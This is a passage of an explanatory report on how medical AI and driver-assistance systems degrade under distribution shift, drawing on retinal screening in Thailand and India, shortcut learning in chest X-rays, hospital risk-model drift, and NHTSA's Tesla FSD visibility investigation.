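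### What the eye system reads

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness without early treatment. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Nurses in local clinics therefore photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to a specialist. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that results typically took one to two weeks to arrive.

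Google's system grades the same kind of photograph on a five-point scale within minutes. To build it, Google hired 54 specialists, who made 880,000 diagnoses on 130,000 images, according to The Nation Thailand's *Hospital-business partnership aims to combat blindness in Thailand*. A separate model first rejects any photograph that isn't clear enough to grade.

The system did well in development. On 9,963 American images in 2016, it caught 97.5% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 93.4% of the rest at one setting. The 2019 Thai study then tested it on 25,326 stored photographs from the national screening programme. The system caught 97% of cases and correctly cleared 96% of the rest, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders. Its accuracy seemed to hold up in the new country, but the test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade, so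 it could not show how many the system would reject in a working clinic.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using the system. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Without eye drops, the pupil opens wide only in a dim room, and a narrow pupil makes the photograph dark or blurred.

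Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning.

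Rejected photographs can cause more needless trips to a specialist than the model's own errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom need a specialist, and the system rejects the photographs of 200 patients at random. If all 200 are sent to a specialist, 180 make the trip for nothing. Among the other 800 patients, 720 don't need a specialist, and if the system wrongly flags 5% of them, it sends another 36 on a needless trip. The rejections cause five times as many needless trips as the false alarms, but an accuracy figure based on gradable images leaves out the rejected photographs.

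This was a covariate shift, because the photographs had changed but the signs of disease in a clear photograph had not. Because the system checked image quality, the shift led to refused photographs instead of wrong diagnoses. Amodei and colleagues had wanted models to request help in such cases, but in Thailand help was scarce and far away. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics with few resources could produce. Google's team responded by working with local staff on new routines, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases, and considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

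### The Thai trial and later use

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. It caught 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, while the regional retina specialists who checked each image caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without it. The system's diagnoses therefore remained accurate in live use.

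The trial doesn't show that Google had solved the problems with rejected images. Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of accuracy, apparently this trial, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines those with signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. In a comment on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee wrote that several hoped-for benefits remained unproven, including that more patients would see a specialist if they got their result on the spot. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) now provides some evidence for that benefit. It reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment, although the effect may differ between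 countries and systems.

The largest check of Google's system in routine use comes from southern India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites, out of more than 600,000 people the system had screened. Among gradable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly identified 96.4% of the others as not severe. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. Most of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily. The team left out images on which the three human graders could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

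The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, about the same share as in Thailand, while the specialists judged only 13.1% ungradable. The specialists could therefore grade at least 351 photographs, or one in 13, that the system rejected. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses, and that each institution could change it.

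Age mattered more than any other factor examined. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because older people's eyes are more often cloudy and their pupils open less. Some of these patients may need an eye doctor anyway, so not every referral after a rejected photograph is wasted. At the Indian sites, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if none was good enough.

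In October 2024, Google licensed the model to three companies that aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. One of them, Perceptra, is to provide about a million in Thailand (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*). Nearly all the screenings up to then had taken place in India, so national use in Thailand was still only planned. *From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) calls diabetic eye screening the clearest success for AI in eye care, partly because clinics take the photographs in a standard way, which the Thai clinics had trouble doing.

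### A network that recognised the hospital

The Thai system rejected pictures it could not read. A model can also accept a picture and base its answer on the wrong part of it. This can happen through shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that appears with the disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was high partly because most of its X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and partly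 because an X-ray there was labelled as pneumonia if its report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network had probably learned to tell the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues trained a similar network to identify the source of an X-ray, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

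Knowing the hospital is very useful if one hospital has almost 30 times the pneumonia rate of the other. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the rest came from NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It puts a random pneumonia case above a random other case whenever the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

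0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.861 for this rule. A change in prevalence within one population does not affect AUROC, but pooling two populations with different prevalences can inflate it if the model can distinguish between them.

The inflated score of 0.931 explains most of the apparent fall in Indiana. The same network's AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, both lower than its 0.815 in Indiana. The network had never reached 0.931 at telling sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital, which is the task a doctor would want it for.

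To test whether differences in disease rates cause the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
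| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. With unequal rates, its score at those hospitals rose and its score in Indiana seems to have fallen. The fall is less certain than the rise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each score there could be off by about 0.09 either way.

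A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays perfectly, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

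External validation can expose a shortcut that depends on the hospital, but not one that comes from common medical practice. For example, many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital yet miss untreated patients. The Epic sepsis model had a similar fault, since it reacted to treatment that doctors had already begun.

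### Darker skin and handheld cameras

Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients at the same site. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review that pooled earlier studies, found that the AUROC of skin-lesion classifiers was 0.07 lower on darker skin. At that difference, a classifier that scores 0.90 on lighter skin would score 0.83 on darker skin and wrongly rank 17 in 100 pairs of patients instead of 10. The review also found that AUROCs were lowest with smartphone images and highest in specialist clinics.

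Unbalanced training data is a likely cause, because most public collections consist mainly of images of light skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* also describes the opposite gap, in which a classifier trained mainly on East Asian patients did poorly on White Americans. Only 2.1% of the images in the collections it discusses were labelled with skin type, so many developers could not have checked for a gap. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, finds that studies still rarely report accuracy separately by skin type. It adds that differences in lesion type, or in how staff take the pictures, can be mistaken for an effect of skin colour.

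The benefit of training on more suitable images is clearer in eye screening. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested a commercial system developed on hospital photographs of widened pupils. Field workers in India took the test pictures with a handheld camera and without eye drops. The system correctly identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, though it may have rejected some of the others as unreadable. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) describes a different system, trained on handheld pictures from 9,778 people at 20 Indian sites. It correctly identified 94% of the cases that needed a referral and 96% of those that did not. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the second system was tested on pictures from the same sites as its training data and the first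 was not.

Image readers don't always perform differently across patient groups. The British health service tested several eye-screening systems on more than 200,000 screenings, and one made by the Indian company Remidio performed consistently across age, sex and ethnicity, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy*, which draws partly on the company's own account.

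### Whether larger models close the gaps

The 2018 pneumonia network had about 7 million parameters and worked on images reduced in resolution. Many newer image readers start from a foundation model, a much larger network that developers first train on a huge general collection of images and then adapt to a particular task. The first stage, pretraining, should expose the model to more kinds of scanners and patients than any one hospital can supply.

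*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that chest X-ray models generally improved with more pretraining images, up to 3.5 million. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes pretrained 3D radiology models that outside institutions adapted to their own data and then tested. Across these tests, the pretrained models beat models trained from scratch, most clearly where there were few local examples. This shows that pretrained models are easier to adapt, but it doesn't show that a hospital can use one unchanged.

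*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (2026) compares groups of patients, which *nnFoundation* does not. With equal numbers of scans, some models did better on African patients and others on non-African patients. This is more encouraging than a consistent disadvantage for African patients, but the study covered only two tasks, and the African datasets often lacked information about the patients.

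Larger models can still use the shortcut that Zech and colleagues reported in 2018, relying on signs of where an image was made. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites evidence that many models for microscope slides represent a medical centre's staining style more strongly than the type of tissue or cancer. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) traces the failures of brain-scan models on new datasets to a similar cause. In breast screening, *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (2026) compared five types of model on data from four countries. AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models moved to a new dataset, and a foundation model's reported advantage could reverse when the other models were trained under the same conditions.

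So larger models seem to raise accuracy and reduce the number of local examples a hospital needs, but each site still has to test them. Google's breast-screening system is one example. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, including many that appeared only in the following years, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. It cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the human reader, and the researchers found no systematic gaps between demographic groups.

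The researchers then connected the system to 12 London screening sites, where it read 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, report that current images differed from the historical ones used in training, and that the team had to adjust the threshold for flagging a case. One plausible reason is a difference between machines, since *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found that performance differed greatly from one device to another.

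The team adjusted the threshold based on how many women the system would recall for further tests, which they could see immediately. The earlier test had followed women for 39 months to find out who had cancer. A new threshold can return recalls to the intended level within weeks. But the team could not have told from the recall rate alone whether the new images had made the system worse at distinguishing cancers from harmless shadows.

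## Hospital risk models as treatment and records change

A risk model can become less accurate even at the hospital where it was built, because doctors adopt new treatments, the mix of patients changes, and administrators replace the codes and software used for records. In most long studies, these changes harm a model's calibration more than its AUROC. The model can also cause some of the change, because doctors who act on its warnings alter the outcomes that a later version is trained on.

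### What changes around the model

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* describes a list of 14 kinds of shift by Samuel Finlayson of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues. They sort the shifts into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour.

A new treatment usually causes concept shift, while new patients can cause covariate shift, for example when a city hospital buys a suburban one and the two share a record system.

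A change in doctors' habits can change what an input means. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that, like the first Epic model, relies partly on doctors' earlier actions, in this case ordering a lactate test. If the hospital starts ordering the test for many more patients, an order is no longer a strong sign of sepsis.

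A new record system can make a model's predictions worse even when patients and doctors stay the same. One set of intensive-care records from Boston has six item numbers for body temperature, some for Celsius and some for Fahrenheit. If a model uses only some of these numbers and the hospital switches to one of the others, the model no longer receives the patient's temperature.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

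Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that many patients develop while in hospital for something else. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict it, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003. They then tested the unchanged models on patients from the next nine years.

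The seven models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. Over the same years, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to Van Calster and colleagues. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would predict 77 injuries per 1,000 admissions when only 62 occurred, which is 24% too many.

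The patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Those changes would normally raise the injury rate, so they probably don't explain why it fell. Safer care is a more likely reason, which would make the fall partly concept shift, much like EuroSCORE's growing overestimate of deaths after heart surgery.

The overestimate grew over time for the regressions, which add up weighted inputs, but stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis and colleagues found that the growing overestimate was strongly linked to the falling injury rate. The two groups of models diverged as the relations between inputs and injury changed.

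*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. Calibration again worsened for every model, but less for the random forest and neural network than for most regressions. However, one regression, fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small, did about as well as the random forest. How a model is fitted may therefore matter as much as whether it is a regression.

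Other evidence suggests the opposite. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions that measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. On later patients, logistic regression stayed close to 1, while the tree-based models fell to between 0.88 and 0.93, so their predictions were somewhat too extreme. A hospital therefore can't prevent a model's performance from declining over time just by choosing a certain type of model.

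### Cancer patients who had fewer tests

Since January 2019, cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania have used a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is at least 10%, the clinic prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for end-of-life care.

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 visits to 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the mortality model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%.

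The likely cause is missing data. The model uses blood tests and other information from the previous six months, and many patients were staying away from hospitals. The share of visits with no recent laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and more than a quarter of visits took place remotely. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for visits with a recent test and 1.5% for visits without one.

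Before the pandemic, a patient without recent tests was probably fairly healthy, because doctors test sicker patients more often. In 2020, a lack of recent tests could also mean that a sick patient was afraid to come in. If so, the relationship between missing tests and patients' health had changed, which is concept shift.

The average predicted risk fell from about 13% to 11%, and missing tests can explain only part of that fall. The rise in the share of visits without tests would by itself have lowered the average by about 0.9 percentage points, less than half of the total. The rest came from lower scores among patients who did have a recent test. These patients may have had fewer tests than usual, or some may have been less ill, since the observed death rate also fell, from 7.4% to 6.4%.

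The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall ranking did not markedly decline. The average prediction was about 1.8 times the actual death rate before the pandemic and 1.7 times afterwards, so the model overestimated risk by nearly the same factor. But it missed more of the patients who died, because a prompt requires a score of at least 10% and the lower scores left more of these patients below that threshold. A hospital that monitored only AUROC and average calibration could have overlooked the problem.

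The size of the fall in the share of patients flagged is uncertain. Parikh and colleagues compared patients who appeared only before the pandemic with those who appeared only in the later period. The later group presumably included many new patients, whose records would have been short in any year. When the researchers scored a random visit for each patient instead of the first, the share flagged fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

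When the model misses a patient, the clinician gets no prompt to discuss the patient's wishes for care, and may not have that conversation. Parikh and colleagues, quoted in Physician's Weekly, note that underestimating the risk of death is associated with aggressive care at the end of life. Some patients may therefore have had treatment in their last months that they would have declined if asked. The scores began to recover towards the end of 2020, presumably because routine visits and tests resumed.

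### A sepsis predictor and a new set of codes

The health news site STAT and researchers at MIT tested how sepsis models' performance changes over time. In *AI Gone Astray*, the technical supplement to STAT's article, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. The commercial models' code was not public, so the team built its own versions from published lists of inputs. One version used more than 40 kinds of input, like Epic's model, and another used only age and six vital signs, like a model from the company Dascena.

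The team trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and on everyone treated later. The table shows the networks' AUROCs.

| Years tested | Epic-style inputs | Epic-style inputs without diagnosis codes | Vital signs and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.723 |
| 2011–2013 | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.726 |
| 2014–2016 | 0.578 | 0.721 | 0.730 |
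| 2017–2019 | 0.525 | 0.671 | 0.707 |

The Epic-style network's predictions ended up barely better than guessing. In October 2015, the hospital had switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of an international list of diagnosis codes. The network had been trained only on the old codes, so it could not use the new ones. A patient with diabetes or heart failure would have looked like a patient without the condition.

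The codes had also done little to improve the network's predictions. When the team shuffled patients from all years together before splitting them into training and test sets, the network had an AUROC of 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The shuffled test did not reveal the problem, because its training data included both editions.

The performance of simpler models fell much less after the switch. A logistic regression on the same Epic-style inputs fell from 0.706 to 0.626 with the codes, and from 0.715 to 0.633 without them. The new codes therefore explain most of the network's decline but almost none of the regression's. In the VA study, the regressions' performance declined faster, but patients and care changed gradually there, whereas the Boston network lost several inputs at once.

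Some of the remaining decline may come from changes in testing. Yang and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which depends partly on what staff order. Over the years, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Fewer early samples can delay the recorded onset even if infections begin no later.

Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, also blame mergers, including one with Lahey Health in 2019 that brought in suburban patients. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the codes. Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that acquisitions and partnerships might have changed how staff took samples, but the experiment did not test this. For the codes, the researchers could remove the suspected cause and measure the difference. The network's AUROC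 had also already dropped to 0.578 in 2014–2016, so a merger in 2019 can't have caused most of the decline.

The experiment does not show how accurate Epic's or Dascena's own products were. It also left the model unchanged for a decade, although a hospital could have retrained it after the switch.

### How a useful warning can spoil the next model

The changes described so far come from outside the model, but a model that helps patients can also create a feedback loop that makes its own training data misleading.

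Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients a year arrive with low blood pressure and a high lactate level, and that 300 of them die under usual care. A model trained on these records predicts a 30% risk of death for such patients. The hospital sends an alert whenever the risk is at least 15%, so doctors treat all 1,000 early, and only 100 die. In the new records, these patients have a 10% death rate. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records alone, the new version predicts a 10% risk and sends no alert. Doctors return to usual care, and deaths rise back to 300 a year.

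| Year | Records used for training | Predicted risk | Alert | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model yet | – | No | 300 |
| 1 | Year 0 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | Year 1 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | Year 2 | 30% | Yes | 100 |

The 10% prediction is correct for patients who get early treatment. But to decide whom to treat, a doctor needs to know the risk without early treatment, and the records from year 1 no longer show that risk.

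The usual calibration checks can make the problem worse. In year 1, the original model predicts 300 deaths and only 100 occur, so it appears to overestimate risk threefold. Someone monitoring calibration would reasonably conclude that the model had aged and needed retraining, but retraining removes the alert. The VA kidney-injury models also overestimated risk, but this loop can't explain why, because researchers built them years after the patients were treated and no doctor had acted on their predictions.

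Keeping old records slows the loop down. If the hospital retrains every year on all its records since year 0, the predicted risk falls to 20%, then 17%, 15% and 14%, so the alerts continue for four years instead of one. The effect would probably be milder in real hospitals, because doctors don't follow every alert and may keep treating such patients early even without an alert.

Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York simulated the loop using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from their own health system and Beth Israel Deaconess. Vaid explains in HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools* that problems begin when a model's use changes relationships in the data and those changes enter the medical records. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios.

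In one scenario, a hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once. The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly clears. If it had cleared 80% of survivors before, it would clear between 49% and 73% afterwards. Some patients with danger signs survive because of treatment, which makes survivors harder to distinguish from patients who die. To catch as many deaths as before, the model therefore has to flag more survivors.

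The other scenarios involved two models. When a hospital built a model to predict deaths after using one to predict kidney injury, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When it used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Introducing a new model can therefore make an existing one less accurate, even if the hospital has never retrained it. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, and recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

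These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works, which probably explains the wide ranges. Measuring the loop in a real hospital would require the kind of tracking Vaid recommends, because ordinary records don't show whether an alert led a doctor to treat a patient.

### Recent studies of ageing models

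Newer studies that follow an unchanged model for several years mostly find, as Davis and colleagues did, that ranking stays fairly steady while calibration worsens. The largest concerns a VA score that estimates the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found no significant change in performance between the 2016 and 2018 scores, but a later decline, mainly around the pandemic. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

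The share of correct flags fell by 22%, nearly matching the 21% fall in the share of veterans who were hospitalised or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. In both years, the top tenth of scores included about 48% of these veterans, so the score still ranked veterans about as well. The VA flags a fixed share of veterans, so the number of flags doesn't fall when fewer people go to hospital. Some of the extra false positives may also have been veterans who needed hospital care but avoided it during the pandemic.

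The decline still affects how the VA can use the score. The VA tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Among the flagged veterans who received it, false positives rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores. According to an interview about the study in HMP Global Learning Network, palliative care can also help patients who are not close to death, so those visits were not necessarily wasted. But the measure is now less informative about care for the veterans at greatest risk. Kolla and colleagues also found that calibration had worsened in the highest-risk groups, while AUROC stayed stable.

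A poorly calibrated model can mislead a hospital about how many beds it needs, even if its AUROC stays high. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits in Perth, Western Australia, from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted. Without retraining, its average AUROC on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 from the training years. But its forecast of the beds needed each day, the sum of the patients' probabilities, was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with almost zero in the training years.

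With about 208 visits a day, an average error of only 3.6 percentage points per patient is enough to put the forecast off by 7.4 beds, if most of the errors are in the same direction. Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Even the retrained models' bed forecasts got worse over the six years. Williams and colleagues note that each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes had little effect on the models.

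A model's performance can also decline only slightly as it ages. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with no retraining. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without. The average gap between predicted and observed rates differed more noticeably, at 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without.

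Some models have stayed good enough to use unchanged. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC over the years. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models, but not enough to alter their clinical usefulness, measured by weighing correct alarms against false ones.

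A kidney-injury model for COVID-19 patients also remained accurate as new variants spread, according to *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023). The evidence that it stayed well calibrated is weaker. Its estimated calibration error rose from 0.02 in the first wave to 0.12 in the Omicron wave. The increase was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty range for the Omicron estimate was 0.04 to 0.47, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in calibration.

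## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It is mainly examining whether the cars detect when their camera images become too poor to use and warn the driver in time. It has not established a defect.

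### A driver who must choose the conditions

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla's cars also used radar until mid-2021, when the company began phasing it out. At that point Tesla added a "degradation detection" system through a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The system is meant to recognise when the cameras are working badly and alert the driver. In effect it detects unfamiliar or unusable input, though this is an inference, not NHTSA's description.

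Google's eye-screening system had a similar check, but a nurse had time to retake a rejected photograph or refer the patient. A car at 70 mph covers 31 metres a second, so its check has to work much faster, and only the person in the driver's seat can help.

The driver also decides where and when to use the system. In a 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the first crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system operates. Waymo, by contrast, sets the weather limits for its driverless taxis.

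Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. In an email to the company, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, contrasted these instructions with Tesla's public statements, including one that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

Glare can also interfere with driver monitoring, because a driver facing a low sun is fairly likely to be wearing sunglasses. A cabin camera tracks the driver's face and eyes, but Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Tesla says that FSD version 15, which it began releasing in November 2026, makes the monitoring available more often with hats and sunglasses. Monitoring in that version is less strict in the faster driving profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla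 Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD system on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system. In one of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. That car was a 2021 Model Y, and the Teslas in the other three crashes were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

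On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or presses for a recall. By then the case covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA also found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, though NHTSA's description may not apply to all nine crashes.

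In 2024 the allegation was that the system failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026 it narrowed to a claim that the system failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla could answer the first allegation by making FSD drive better in fog, but the second concerns whether FSD detects when it can't drive well.

Tesla began work on an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The effect might have been only an earlier warning, and the other six crashes would presumably have happened in much the same way. NHTSA's concern therefore extends to the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

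The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The report on the fatal crash came seven months after it happened, and in a separate audit NHTSA asked Tesla when it had first learned of other incidents that may have been reported late. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

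People crash in fog too, so finding out whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver would require the number of miles each drives in fog, as well as a complete count of crashes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without FSD, but not for mileage by weather.

### Why a warning might come late

A degradation detector faces the same trade-off as a hospital alarm. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its positive predictive value is only 8%, or about 11 false alarms for each correct one. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a car that slowed down at each one would annoy or endanger the drivers behind it.

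The developers can require stronger evidence before an alarm, but fog often thickens gradually, so the warning would then come later. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 117 metres to stop. Without braking, the car covers that distance in under four seconds. If the warning comes one second before impact, this driver will not reach the brake in time.

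NHTSA seems to have this trade-off in mind. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a list of 24 requests sent to Tesla on 2 July, the agency asks about every change made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have done so because there were too many false alarms. A quieter alert is less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen is more likely to miss it.

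### Too few examples or too little signal

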